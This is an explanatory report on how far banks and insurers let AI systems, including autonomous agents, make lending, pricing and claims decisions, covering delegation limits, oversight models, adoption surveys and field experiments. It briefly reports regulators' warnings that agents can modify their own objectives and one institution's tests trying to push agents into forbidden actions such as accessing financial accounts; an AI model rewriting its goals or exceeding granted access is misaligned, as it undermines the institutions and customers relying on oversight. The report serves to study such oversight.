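# When banks and insurers may let AI make wider business decisions

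## What it means to give AI authority over business decisions

Banks and insurers decide whether to lend and at what price, whether to insure a building, whether to pay a claim, and whether to stop a suspicious card payment. Software has made some of these decisions for decades. AI agents are a newer kind of system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as databases or payment systems. A bank that lets an agent approve loans has given it delegated authority, which is permission to make a defined kind of decision on the institution's behalf, within stated limits. Institutions delegated decisions to people long before they had computers, and the rules they wrote for doing so show what a grant of authority normally contains.

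### Lending limits and binding authorities

A bank's board approves a credit policy rather than reviewing each loan, and under that policy senior credit staff give each loan officer a lending limit. The limit usually counts everything the borrower already owes the bank, so that an officer cannot split one large loan into three small ones. It may be lower for unsecured loans, and the policy may rule out lending to certain trades. Suppose a bakery asks for £40,000 to replace its ovens, and the officer's limit is £50,000. If the bakery owes the bank nothing else, the officer can approve the loan alone. If it already owes £25,000, the total would be £65,000, so a more senior officer or a credit committee must decide.

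New loan officers often start with no authority to approve loans and write them up for someone else to sign. Managers raise an officer's lending limit once they have seen enough of the officer's files and staff outside the lending team have sampled the loans and compared their arrears with those on the bank's other loans. Managers lower it when the officer breaks policy or losses climb, and sometimes just because the bank wants to lend less. An officer who moves from small-business loans to property finance can expect to have to earn a new limit.

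Insurers go further and delegate to outside firms. A managing general agent (called a coverholder at Lloyd's of London) can bind the insurer, that is, commit it to a policy without asking first. A written agreement sets out the kinds of risk the agent may accept, the largest sum insured, the territory, the pricing method and the total premium the agent may write in a year. The agent regularly sends the insurer lists of policies and claims. The insurer audits the agent's files and can end the arrangement.

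That yearly total matters more for software than for a person. A loan officer who handles four applications a day under a £50,000 limit can commit the bank to at most £200,000 a day. Software with the same limit and a thousand applications in the queue could commit £50 million overnight. Per-loan limits rely on people working slowly, so a bank that applies them to software also needs to cap the total. Software also has no job or reputation to lose, so someone in the bank has to answer for what it does. *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (Cao, 2026) argues that, as well as assessing an agent's capability, banks must settle the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. A good binding agreement already covers most of these points.

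### Scoring models and agents

Much lending already relies on fixed scoring models. A scoring model estimates the chance of default from a set list of inputs, such as years in business, turnover and missed payments, which it weights by a formula that developers fitted to past loans. The bank compares the estimate with a cut-off. The same inputs give the same score until someone refits the formula, and the model cannot look up a missing input. Validation is a check, by people who did not build a system, that it is fit for its intended use. The fixed inputs and formula make this fairly straightforward for a scoring model, because the checkers can run it on old applications whose outcomes the bank knows.

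The cut-off for approving a loan depends on a business decision about the bank's margin. Let *m* be the margin the bank earns on a loan that the borrower repays, and *l* the share of the loan it loses when the borrower defaults. Ignoring running costs, a loan with default probability *p* breaks even when (1 − *p*) × *m* = *p* × *l*, so lending is profitable only when *p* is below *m* / (*m* + *l*). With a margin of 5% and a loss of 45%, the cut-off is 10%. If the bank raises the margin to 8%, the cut-off rises to about 15%, and a bakery with a 12% chance of default gets a loan that the bank would have refused at the lower margin. (More expensive loans also push some borrowers into default, so the real calculation is harder.) A system that applies a 10% cut-off has authority over individual loans, but one that sets the margin has authority over what kind of lender the bank is.

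An AI agent would handle the bakery's application differently. Staff would give it a goal, such as reaching a decision on the loan. It might pull the bakery's accounts, query the bank's payment records, email the owner about a missing tax return, run the scoring model, draft terms and, if it has access to the right systems, send the offer and release the money. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, defines agentic AI in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) as systems that perform complex and extended tasks autonomously, often with limited human oversight. The steps depend on what the agent finds, and an agent built on a language model may take different steps on the same file on different days. Old applications are a weaker test of an agent because replaying them cannot show how applicants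 would have answered its questions.

A system's authority doesn't depend on how sophisticated it is. The Financial Stability Board reports that several banks use machine-learning models to approve or decline applications for credit cards and car loans. These scoring models have more authority over customers than most AI agents do.

### From advice to the choice of goals

Three terms describe how people oversee a system as it works. Human-in-the-loop means a person approves each output or action before it takes effect. Human-on-the-loop means the system acts on its own while a person monitors it and can step in. Human-in-command means people set the system's goals, limits and degree of autonomy but do not review each decision. The Financial Stability Board suggests human-in-the-loop where accuracy matters more than speed, as in approving a health insurance claim. Its example of human-on-the-loop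 is a chatbot that handles routine questions and alerts staff when a customer becomes frustrated. The Board links human-in-command to highly autonomous systems such as agents.

| Degree of authority | The bakery's £40,000 loan | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises | The system estimates the default risk; the officer weighs it with everything else and decides | Human-in-the-loop |
| AI drafts | The system writes the credit report and proposes terms; the officer edits, signs and sends | Human-in-the-loop |
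| AI acts after approval | The system settles on an offer; the officer approves it; the system sends it and releases the money | Human-in-the-loop |
| AI acts within limits | The system grants any loan up to £50,000 that meets policy and passes the rest to an officer | Human-on-the-loop if someone watches the decisions, human-in-command if nobody does |
| AI chooses among business goals | The system decides whether the bank should lend more to bakeries this quarter, and at what margin | Human-in-command |

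Real systems exist at most of these degrees. In an advisory role, one large regional bank in the Financial Stability Board's case studies uses machine learning to warn staff about small firms whose cash flow is weakening. In 2022, the warnings covered over 95% of the small-business loans that went bad, at least three months ahead, and the bank reports that over 80% of the borrowers it identified as at risk avoided default. The advice sounds very good, but some of those borrowers would have recovered anyway, and the case study includes no comparison with similar borrowers whom the bank left alone. It also gives no count of false alarms.

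In another of the FSB's cases, a medium-sized commercial bank uses an "AI Approver Assistant" for drafting. It extracts figures from a small firm's financial documents and writes the credit narrative. Preparing a preliminary proposal used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes. The accuracy of the extraction was "over 80%", so close to one figure in five may be wrong. That error rate is tolerable when an approver checks the draft against the accounts, but it would be too high for a system that released money based on those figures.

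When an AI moves from drafting decisions to acting on them after approval, the officer's job changes from writing the decision to checking it. A person still has to approve each one, but how well that works as a safeguard depends on the officer's time and attention. An officer who clears 200 files in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. At that pace, the bank has in practice handed most of the decision to the AI, even though it has formally delegated nothing.

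Delegated authority in the strict sense begins when the AI acts within limits. The bank then needs escalation boundaries, which are stated conditions under which an agent must stop, ask for approval or hand over to a person. For the bakery, these might be a total debt above £50,000, accounts more than a year old, or an owner who also works for the bank. By October 2026 the FSB was calling for clear, risk-based triggers of this kind, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

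Choosing business goals differs from making other business decisions because it changes the limits on all of them. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) assigns risk appetite, the amount and types of risk an institution is willing to take, to the board and senior management. But a bank could accidentally give an agent some of that authority. If it tells an agent to increase small-business lending while keeping arrears low, the agent has to trade growth against losses, perhaps by charging bakeries more and no longer lending to restaurants. The FSB also warns that agents can set or modify their own objectives as they learn from their surroundings; a loan officer with a £50,000 limit, by contrast, has no comparable way to rewrite the credit policy.

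### How far institutions have gone

Britain has the longest run of figures, from four industry surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms said they already used AI, up from 58% in 2022. Some 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making. *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, published by The Stack, reports that 24% of these were semi-autonomous, meaning the systems made a range of decisions alone but needed human oversight for critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. Firms rated 62% of their uses as low in materiality, according to Financial Institutions News, so much of the automation concerned decisions with minor consequences.

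The next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), appeared on 26 October 2026 and is the first in the series to matter much for agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. Of 196 firms that replied, 105 completed the full questionnaire, and 80% of those had deployed AI agents. Firms could have agents of several kinds. 80% of firms had agents that supported decisions, 46% had agents that carried out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two of the 105 firms, had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and finish actions with little real-time human involvement.

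This 2% is a share of firms and covers only agents, whereas the 2% from 2024 is a share of AI uses of every kind, so the matching figures don't show that nothing has changed. The 46% would include a firm whose agent only resets passwords by rule, so it doesn't mean that nearly half of British finance lets agents decide about customers' money. DIGIT's account has a more relevant figure for that, which is that no more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, make payments or approve outcomes for customers, such as the bakery's loan.

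Worldwide figures look higher. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers responses from 352 financial firms, including 203 fintechs (technology-led financial companies), between October 2025 and January 2026. It found that 81% were adopting AI at some level and 52% were in "active adoption" of agentic AI. The 52% is made up of 29% that were piloting it and 23% that had reached the stages the centre calls scaling or transforming. The university's announcement, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), describes the whole 52% as "experimenting". Fintechs, which outnumber traditional institutions in the sample, were ahead of them by 57% to 45%. Firms took part voluntarily, many through partner networks and LinkedIn, which probably attracted firms that were keener on AI.

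A pilot is very weak evidence that a bank has given an agent authority. The bank may run it on invented applications, or have an officer redo every real one, and the agent may have no power to commit money. Full deployment means only that the system is in use, so a firm whose agent summarises meetings counts the same as one whose agent grants loans. Loose definitions make the totals vary even more. Banking Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. That is about 58% of all firms, compared with 2% with broad autonomy in the British survey a few months later. The gap is far too wide to come from differences between countries, and the two surveys probably define autonomy differently. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises taking adoption claims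 "with a pinch of salt" because the industry has no clear definition. Judging by the more detailed British questions, agents are common, but few have authority over money or customers.

### Whether familiarity justifies more authority

If staff have worked with an AI agent for a year and nothing has gone badly wrong, the bank has some reason to let it do more, but the evidence is limited. As agents spread, one argument for trusting them further is that people have got used to them. Banks come to trust loan officers in a similar way.

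If a system has made *n* independent decisions without a serious error, the bank can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 300 clean loans, the system could still be making one serious error in every hundred decisions. To rule out a rate above one in ten thousand with the same confidence, the bank needs about 30,000 clean decisions. Lending mistakes also take time to appear, since the bakery may take two years to default, and the bank never learns what would have happened to applicants it turned away. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but a flaw in one system can affect every similar file. Thousands of decisions made in a good economy may therefore be weak evidence of how the system will perform in the first month of a recession.

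If an officer corrected the agent's drafts all year, the good results reflect the work of both and do not show how the agent would perform alone. To measure that, the bank would have to save each draft before the officer changed it and score that version separately. The system may also have changed in the meantime. The Financial Stability Board notes that suppliers may replace the model underneath a product without adequate notice, in which case last year's record is for software that the bank no longer runs. This risk matters because outside suppliers provide 53% of the systems that British firms consider highly material. Only 24% of firms in the same survey reported a deep understanding of such systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to a Chinese account of *Financial Times* reporting, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

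Trust can grow during the same year without any of this checking. A reviewer who has seen two hundred sound drafts has good reason to read the next one faster, but will then catch fewer errors. The log shows fewer corrections, and the system appears to the manager to be improving. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, thus makes the log weaker evidence just when the bank wants to rely on it. An approval rate of 99% could mean that the agent is excellent or that the reviewer is inattentive, and another year of approvals would not show which. The bank could find out by adding files with known errors to the queue and seeing whether the reviewer catches them.

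Banks have two reasons to put AI through tests like these, even though managers raise a loan officer's limit on the basis of a few dozen files and a general impression. First, a general impression carries more information about a person. Someone who reads a bakery's accounts well at £40,000 will very likely read them well at £60,000, and a sensible officer asks for help with an unfamiliar case. AI can be less predictable, and the Financial Stability Board lists among common misconceptions the belief that it always operates predictably in the same environment. Second, a bad system damages every portfolio it handles, whereas a bad officer damages only one. Still, the argument for trusting AI on familiarity, as banks do with people, has some force. Banks' trust in people has often been wrong too, and a fair test would compare the agent with the officers the bank actually employs, not with perfection.

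The FSB describes one institution that gathers experience in a more useful way. It started its agents on simple operational tasks, away from financial accounts, customers and legal compliance. Staff test the full range of permitted tasks, repeat the tests at different times to look for changes in performance, and try to push the agents into forbidden actions, such as accessing financial accounts. They keep sampling the agents' work afterwards. This produces a record that someone else could examine, but it covers only simple tasks, so it would only support giving the agents more of those. The agents would need to build a new record before taking on loans, like the officer who moves to property finance.

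Many firms are not collecting a record of their AI systems' outcomes. According to DIGIT, 94% of full respondents to the 2026 British survey had firm-wide AI policies or principles, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and around half reported periodic reviews. Without either, another year with the same agent will make a firm more familiar with it but produce little evidence about its decisions. Familiarity is a fair reason to choose a system for the next round of testing, but a weak reason to give it wider authority unless somebody has measured the current version's outcomes on the kind of decision the bank wants to delegate.

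### The case for delegating and the case for waiting

Supporters of delegation point to speed, consistency and lower cost. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* predicts better fraud detection, faster service and higher productivity. In one case reported by the FSB, front-line staff at a large international insurer send about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary underwriting assessment. Each assessment used to take one to three working days, and an AI system now drafts it in about 45 seconds. In another, a large bank built an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to catch them. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and the bank reports that it helped cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year, compared with the same period a year earlier.

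In both cases, though, people still approve the result. The insurer's underwriters review every draft, and the bank's fraud analysts approve every new rule. So the gains support using AI but are only weak evidence for giving it authority. Once the draft takes 45 seconds, only the reviewer's time is left to save, and the bank or insurer has to weigh that saving against the errors the reviewer would have caught. Removing the officer might get the bakery its answer on Monday instead of Tuesday.

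Nobody can approve each of millions of card payments while customers wait at the till, and a bank that insisted on human approval would have to let fraud through. The Financial Stability Board warns that an institution without AI may be less able to monitor and manage fraud, and its warning is most convincing for decisions like these. A wrongly blocked payment is also fairly easy to put right. Reversibility, meaning how fully and easily a decision can be undone after it takes effect, is much lower for the bakery's loan once the owner has spent the money on ovens. For both payments and loans, consistency has risks as well as benefits, because a system that treats similar cases alike will also repeat the same mistake on all of them.

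Those who would wait also worry about speed. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, traced the new risks of agents mainly to "the ability for something to be done at pace", in The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). An agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong in any of them, and the Financial Stability Board considers it impractical for people to monitor agents' decisions in real time as their use grows. That weakens human-on-the-loop oversight where a bank would most want it. An officer watching a screen of loan approvals may have the power to intervene but no realistic chance of noticing when intervention is needed.

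The FCA's *The Mills Review* argues that as firms and consumers delegate more to AI, the risk shifts from harm within one firm towards harm across the system. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered what might happen when many agents respond to similar information, and the Bank warned that autonomous systems could amplify market swings and pressure on liquidity, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). A bank can test its own agent thoroughly and still miss this risk, because it comes from everyone else's agents. Some of the most experienced firms seem to agree that autonomous trading should wait. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网, citing the *Financial Times*.

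Waiting has drawbacks too, and a bank learns nothing from it unless it uses the time. One way to do so is to run the agent in parallel with a loan officer. The officer decides on loans as before, while the agent records its own decisions, which nobody can see or act on during the trial. Staff compare the two sets of decisions once the loans have had time to go bad. The bank has to pay for both in the meantime, and it still won't know whether the applicants the officer refused would have repaid. But it could then give the agent a first limit, perhaps £10,000 a loan with a cap on the daily total, based on the kind of evidence a credit committee would accept for a new officer.

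## Field experiments comparing machine, human and joint decisions

Three field experiments have compared machine, human and joint decisions at financial institutions. The first compared an automated system with the staff who approve car loans. In the second, some lenders could adjust the credit limits that an AI model recommended. The third compared investment advice from an AI with advice on which a banker had the final say. All three used random assignment, which banks' ordinary loan records lack.

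### What ordinary loan records hide

A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. Suppose 2,000 small firms apply for loans. Half are strong applicants, of whom 4% would default, and half are weak ones, of whom 16% would. The bank sends the strong applicants to a machine, which approves them all, and 40 default. It sends the weak ones to its loan officers, who reject the riskier half, and 40 of the remaining 500 default. The bank's records show a default rate of 4% for the machine and 8% for the officers. The machine appears better because it received stronger applicants, but it screened out nobody, while the officers halved the default rate in their group.

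Testing the machine on the officers' old files would not expose this. Among weak applicants, the bank knows the outcomes only for the 500 that the officers approved. The machine would approve those too, and 8% of the loans in the test would be bad. If it had decided on all 1,000, 16% of its loans would have gone bad. The test would miss most of the machine's mistakes because the officers had refused the riskier half of the applicants.

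Random assignment deals with most of the problem. If the bank assigns each application by coin toss, the machine and the officers each get about 500 strong applicants and 500 weak ones. At the earlier example's 5% lending margin and 45% loss, a repaid loan earns £500 and a default costs £4,500.

| Who decides on the 1,000 applications | Loans granted | Defaults | Default rate | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
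| Machine that approves everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | £0 |
| Loan officers | 750 | 40 | 5.3% | £175,000 |
| Cautious machine that approves only strong applicants | 500 | 20 | 4% | £150,000 |

The officers now do much better than the machine that approves everyone. The cautious machine has the lowest default rate, but it earns £25,000 less than the officers, who found 250 weak applicants worth lending to. So even in a randomised trial, a default rate means little without the number of loans and the profit. The bank also cannot tell which 190 of the 250 applicants the officers refused would have repaid.

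### Car loans: a machine against underwriters

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studies a large American car lender that ran this kind of lottery. The lender bids for loans that car dealers arrange with their customers. Its underwriters, who decide which loans to bid for and at what price, used to handle every application. In 2013 the lender launched an automated system that could replace them entirely, and sent each application to the system or to an underwriter with equal probability. Jansen and colleagues reported in 2021 that about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships had gone through the lottery, leading to some 140,000 loans.

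The lender made a profit of 26.4% on the money it put into the underwriters' loans. Its profit on the machine's loans was 2.7 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 10.2%. The machine's loans also defaulted less often, by 1.6 percentage points from a base of about 23.5%, a relative reduction of 6.8%. The machine and the underwriters made roughly equal numbers of loans, so unlike the cautious machine in the table, this one did not get its results simply by lending to far fewer people.

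Many of the loans were still running when the data ended, so Jansen and colleagues had to estimate part of their profit. These estimates do not seem to explain the machine's advantage, which was 2.5 points among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term fell within the data. However, some of the extra profit came from borrowers paying higher interest rates. The machine charged 0.44 percentage points more on average, or about $66 in the first year of a $15,000 loan.

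The winning model was a simple equation with weights from a regression, according to the online appendix to Jansen and colleagues' article. Banks have used similar scoring models for decades. The underwriters worked from guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers and set interest rates for each tier.

Underwriters could exploit the tiers. If a risky borrower wanted a loan worth more than 125% of the car's value, the lender required an exception and a higher interest rate, which made its bid less likely to win. Underwriters made an unusual number of loans just below 125%, and the borrowers there were riskier than average. After three years, the machine's loans in that band had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans, and its profit advantage there was 27.9%. Indarte (2021), a Wharton finance scholar who discussed the study at a conference, noted that underwriters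 earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed, whereas the machine earned no commission. Part of the machine's advantage may therefore have come from the lender's pay scheme, which the lender could have changed without automation.

Jansen and colleagues measured a loan's complexity by how large the error in a default forecast was likely to be. They found that the machine and the underwriters did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but on riskier and more complex ones the underwriters' results worsened while the machine's stayed fairly stable. Many banks would let software decide the easy loans and pass the hard ones to an officer. At this lender, that would have given people the loans they handled worst. Indarte asked whether complex loans might be easier to manipulate, in which case the gap would again reflect pay more than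 ability. She also noted that the data left out rejected applicants, whose characteristics would have helped to confirm that the lottery was fair.

### Trade credit: lenders who could adjust the model

Unlike the car-loan experiment, in which no underwriter worked with the machine, *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested joint decisions in trade credit. A supplier gives trade credit when it lets a customer pay after delivery, as when a flour mill gives a bakery 45 days to pay, and it has to decide how much to lend. The experiment covered 428 such suppliers, with close to 500,000 customers between them. They all used Credit2B, a credit information service whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay late. Credit2B turns the prediction into a score and a recommended credit limit. Some suppliers' own rules forbade them to depart from the recommendation, and others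 allowed small departures or required a senior manager's approval.

On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider on the customer's page, set to the recommended limit, and told them to adjust it if they had private information about the customer. Moving the slider also changed the credit report, so a lender could depart from the model's recommendation and still have the document that its approval process required. The other half saw the same scores and limits without a slider. Neither group knew that it was in an experiment. Lenders without the slider could still depart from the model's advice to some extent, so the experiment compares more and less human discretion over the same model.

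Compared with the control group, the lenders with sliders moved further from the model's recommendations, by an additional 18% of the recommended limit. They cut many customers' limits slightly and raised a smaller number by a lot, and their total lending did not detectably change.

Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more among customers of the lenders with sliders than in the control group. "Late" meant up to 30 days overdue, which is much less serious than defaulting on a car loan. The customers' credit scores at Experian, a separate agency, rose by almost 3 points more than the control group's, on a 100-point scale. The published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), also reports larger falls in credit risk and larger rises in sales orders for these lenders.

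The improvement in late payment came mostly from privately held customers that had no social media accounts. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with accounts. Lenders' notes on their customers suggest what people could add. One reads, "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer." A supplier may hear such a rumour months before the lost sales appear in any accounts. Lenders had recorded a comment about the customer in 18% of cases with large departures from the model and 6% of cases with small ones.

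In the working paper, late payment also got worse among customers with many suppliers when lenders had the slider, though the statistical evidence was weak. Costello and colleagues think the lenders accepted more risk to win orders, which rose by an estimated 68% more than in the control group. The standard error is nearly half the size of that estimate, so the true figure could be far smaller. A supplier might reasonably accept this risk, since a sale is worth more to it than the credit alone, but a bank would need to know if its officers were making the same trade-off. The published abstract reports only that the effects were more pronounced in competitive markets, so the late-payment result deserves less weight than the overall one.

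Two months is a very short time for judging credit. Credit2B did not save the slider movements, so Costello and colleagues inferred them from the amounts that lenders extended. They had not registered their subgroup comparisons in advance, which raises the risk that some patterns arose by chance. However, an automated search for relevant subgroups found similar ones. The paper discloses that Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

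### Investment advice: a banker with the final say

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 experiment with one of Germany's largest savings banks. The bank was considering letting customers invest in other people's personal loans and wanted to advise them on which to fund. The researchers trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans from a lending platform, using seven facts about each loan, such as its size, its interest rate and the borrower's income. For 73% of loans outside the training data, the network correctly predicted whether the borrower would default.

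Twenty-seven bankers then judged ten loans each, once alone and once after seeing the AI's risk rating. The researchers paid the bankers for accuracy and withheld the AI's recommendation on whether to invest, so that they could not just copy it. The bankers moved towards the AI's view, but their final judgements matched its recommendation only 70% of the time. The joint recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's own, which could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not reduce the quality of the advice. With so few bankers, though, the result is compatible with the joint recommendations being anywhere from roughly 8 points less accurate to 2 points more accurate than the AI's, and it gives no sign that the bankers improved the advice.

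The researchers used random assignment in the second stage, with 130 customers recruited in two branches. Each customer had €100 to invest or keep for each of the same ten loans, and decided once before receiving advice and once after. At least one customer in ten would receive the real result of one decision. One group got the AI's advice, another got the joint advice, and a third got the same joint advice labelled as a banker's own.

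Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the joint advice than the AI's, and 21 points more likely for risky loans. The two kinds of advice sometimes differed, but on the four loans where they were identical, customers still followed the joint advice 79% of the time and the AI's 68%. When customers believed that the banker had worked alone, they followed the advice about as often as when they knew about the AI. In a later online experiment with 100 people, Yang and colleagues gave both groups identical advice and the same accuracy figure of 70%. They found that the banker's involvement worked mainly by increasing emotional trust, and found no evidence that people followed the advice because they thought it was better.

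In this case, following the advice paid. Yang and colleagues estimate that final payoffs were 45% higher with joint advice than with the AI's alone. They calculated this from the logarithm of each payoff, which gives heavy losses a lot of weight, so it does not mean that the average customer earned 45% more euros. Both kinds of advice were right on seven of the ten loans, which is why more obedience helped. If customers follow an extra 15.5 recommendations in every 100, and 70% of those are right, they gain about 11 correct decisions and lose about 5. If only 40% were right, they would gain about 6 and lose about 9. (This assumes that the banker's involvement adds as much weight to bad advice as to good.)

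The bankers made customers more willing to act, but there is no evidence that they caught the AI's mistakes. These are separate reasons for keeping a person involved, so a bank deciding how much authority to give an AI would be wrong to count higher take-up as proof of good oversight. For each loan, the researchers gave customers the joint advice that bankers had produced most often, which smoothed out individual bankers' odd judgements. Customers of a single banker would get more variable advice.

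### Automation bias and needless overriding

The opposite of automation bias is needless overriding, when a reviewer replaces a machine's sound output with a worse judgement. Reviewers may do this because they forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's, or because they feel the machine threatens their authority. More checking reduces automation bias but gives reviewers more chances to override needlessly, so a bank has to know which problem it has.

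If a person overrides the machine on a share *d* of yes-or-no decisions, and a share *a* of those overrides are right, accuracy changes by *d* × (2*a* − 1). An officer who is less accurate than the machine overall can therefore still improve its decisions, as long as more than half of the officer's overrides are right.

The German bankers departed from the AI on 30% of recommendations and accuracy fell by 3 points, which implies that they were right in about 45% of the disagreements. That is too close to 50% to be firm evidence that they overrode the AI needlessly. It is not evidence of automation bias either, since the bankers kept a good deal of their own judgement. But each had only ten files and earned money for accuracy, so the test was much easier than working through a queue of two hundred.

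In the trade-credit experiment, the additional overrides were useful on average, but probably not for customers with many suppliers, where lenders seem to have overridden the model to win business. Costello and colleagues did not test for automation bias, and the lenders who had stuck to the model beforehand were often just following their employers' rules. The car-loan experiment could not reveal harmful overrides or automation bias, because either a machine or a person decided each application alone.

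The most direct evidence of automation bias in lending is another field experiment, Tian Lu's "The Power of Disagreement". According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. The improvement suggests that the officers had probably been deferring to the AI too much. Similarly, Yang and colleagues describe recruiters who screened CVs less well when they trusted a high-performing AI too much.

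Judges seem to err in the opposite direction. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American bail decisions. Courts also see only some of the outcomes, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a hearing. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. Bail differs from lending, and judges have aims beyond prediction. Still, the differences in judges' performance suggest that a bank should score each officer's overrides before deciding who may make them.

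When a loan officer approves a loan that the machine would have refused, the bank finds out who was right, but it never finds out when the officer refuses a loan that the machine would have approved. An officer who overrides the machine only to refuse loans could therefore be wrong every time, and the default figures would not show it. To check these refusals, the bank would have to grant a random sample of the refused loans and accept some losses.

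### How far the results carry

The automated system in each of the three experiments used a fixed set of facts to predict whether someone would repay or pay on time, which led to a price, a credit limit or a recommendation. None of the systems was a language model or an agent. An agent handling the bakery's whole application could make mistakes at other steps, even if it predicted default very well. The experiments therefore support automating the prediction, and in the car lender's case the price, much more than they support delegating the whole application.

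Newer models may well predict better than a regression from 2013, so older studies may understate how well machines can now perform. The age of the evidence also makes the results on human involvement less certain. Costello and colleagues found that people helped mainly where public information was scarce, and a newer system might find information that the Credit2B model lacked. Unlike a credit score, it might also write a persuasive case for a bad loan and so make automation bias worse.

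The experiment also cannot show whether the machine or the underwriters would adapt faster to a downturn, because the car-loan data ended in 2019, before the pandemic, and the United States had no recession during the experiment. Khoei's *When Models Fail* finds that lenders differ widely in how far they automate the underwriting of car loans, and that even a single lender automates some loans and not others. Khoei looks for an explanation in how automated systems performed during the pandemic.

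Indarte doubted that the car-loan results would carry over to small-business lending, where an officer's knowledge of the owner may matter more. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) offer some support for that doubt in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a study of a Chinese small-business lender where loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more profit when decisions drew on soft information, meaning impressions and local knowledge that are hard to put into numbers. They added less when their own interests diverged from the lender's. Both findings are consistent with the trade-credit experiment, and the second is also consistent with the results for car underwriters.

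The Chinese company gave AI full authority and then took it back. According to slides for the same study, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, people made all its decisions from 2016 to 2020, AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023, and since then officers have decided with the AI's advice. A simple comparison of profits across the three periods would be weak evidence, because the pandemic and changes in the Chinese economy would also have affected profits.

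A bank can avoid that problem by continuing to send a small share of applications to officers at random after it delegates. It might send one in twenty, and compare the two sets of loans each year and again in the next downturn. But a bank with default rates similar to the car lender's would need about 11,000 loans in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap in defaults as small as that lender's 1.6 points. A smaller lender could detect only large differences, and might have to share results with other banks or keep the machine's limits low for longer.

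## Insurance claims paid and refused by machine

Some insurers let software pay claims, and others face lawsuits that accuse them of letting software refuse claims. The authority to pay and the authority to refuse need different limits, because a wrong payment usually costs the insurer a sum it can cap in advance, while a wrong refusal costs the customer and saves the insurer money. Insurers get some evidence about their refusals because customers can appeal and some of them win, whereas a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

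### Paying small claims

In July 2025, the German insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to deal with claims for food that spoils when storms cut the power, which can happen to thousands of households on the same night. The project covers claims under A$500 (about US$330). According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, customers ask for no more than A$500 in 95% of cases.

Nemo divides the work among seven AI agents. A planner agent starts the process and assigns the tasks, and a cyber agent protects the customer's data. The coverage agent checks the policy, the weather agent confirms that there was a storm, and the fraud agent looks for signs of a false claim. The payout agent then works out the amount, and the audit agent summarises what the others did. Nemo is a human-in-the-loop system because a claims professional reads the summary and decides whether to pay, according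 to Carpe's *Artificial Intelligence at Allianz*.

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* puts the time from filing to the final human review at less than five minutes, and reports that the whole process has fallen from around seven days to less than one. Most of the remaining time must go on waiting for a reviewer and sending the money, so removing the reviewer would save customers some hours, compared with the six days already saved. Allianz Australia (2026) wrote more cautiously in April that the system "has the potential to" reduce the average time, and the six-day saving may describe good cases. These figures don't cover how many claims Nemo has handled, how often reviewers disagree with it or how many payments later prove wrong.

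Without those numbers, it is hard to say whether the reviewer is worth the expense. Suppose a storm brings 10,000 claims averaging A$300, and 2% of them are false. Paying them all would lose A$60,000. Reviewers who are paid A$60 an hour and spend five minutes on each claim would cost A$50,000. If they caught half of the false claims, they would save only A$30,000, so the insurer would do better to pay automatically and check a sample. At a fraud rate of 5%, the same reviewers would save A$75,000, which is more than they cost.

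Allianz fully automated the processing of 49.7% of its pet insurance claims in Germany in 2025 and paid simple ones within a few hours. For the automated claims, it delegated authority to the system in the strict sense. However, the percentage doesn't separate payments from refusals, and a system that only pays claims has much less power over customers than one that also refuses some.

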